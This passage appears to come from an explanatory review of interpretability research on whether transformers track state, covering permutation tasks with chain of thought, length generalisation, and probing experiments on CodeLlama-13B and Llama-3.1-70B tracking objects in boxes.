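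Changing the written states confirms this division of labour. Errors in older states barely affected accuracy, because the network reads only the latest one. When the latest state was wrong, accuracy fell to 1.7%. A network that always multiplied the state it read by the next element would have been wrong every time, because multiplying two different states by the same element always gives different products.

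Training on lists with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network learned to recover the correct state from its own activations. At the position before the wrong token, the network had already computed the correct one, and attention can retrieve it.

The network could also learn when the researchers left out some intermediate states during training. A linear probe could then read the next three states from the activations at a single position, so the network had apparently learned to take up to three steps at once.

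It did not learn to handle much longer lists. After training on mixed lengths of up to 20, its accuracy fell as follows, while the LSTM remained perfect:

| Length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with chain of thought | 99% | 98% | 87% | 53% | 24% | 9% | 0% |

The multiplication table is the same at every length, so the network probably fails at finding the next element in a longer list. Chain of thought removes the depth limit, but the network still has to learn to look up its inputs in a way that works at any length.

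### Pretrained models on ordinary text

The models in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* were not specially trained to track state. They read descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and then had to list the contents of one box. The last token before the answer contained reliable information about that box but not about the others.

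The researchers also looked for signs that CodeLlama-13B worked through the relevant instructions one by one from layer to layer. If it did, probes for the box's earlier contents should have succeeded in earlier layers than probes for its final contents, but they did not. The model seems to collect the relevant objects from the text in parallel once the question specifies the box.

With this method, when the text says to remove an object, the model marks the object as removed without linking the mark to a particular box. Erasing the mark at the object's own token made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box number's token did not. The researchers predicted three kinds of mistake from this and tested 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

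| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

A model that updated the contents of each box would avoid all three mistakes. The larger model almost never made the third mistake, so its answers must depend partly on the order of the instructions.

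Unlike the permutation task, the box task doesn't require composition. Each instruction names both the object and the box, so the last instruction to mention an object normally determines its location. In the permutation task, a swap of positions 1 and 2 names no object, and its effect on cup A depends on every earlier swap. The hardness of S5 therefore does not imply that texts like those in the box task are hard to track, however long they are. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* also suggests that naming the objects discourages models from tracking states step by step.

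Permutation experiments show what a transformer can learn when it has to compose updates and trains on many examples with answers, but not whether a pretrained model does the same when it reads a story. The box experiments leave open the possibility that pretrained models can compose updates when a text requires it. Li and colleagues used English instructions that refer to positions rather than objects, but they trained their networks on that task. Giving similar instructions to a pretrained model without further training, then applying the same probes and patches, would show whether it composes the updates or still relies on a shortcut in the text.
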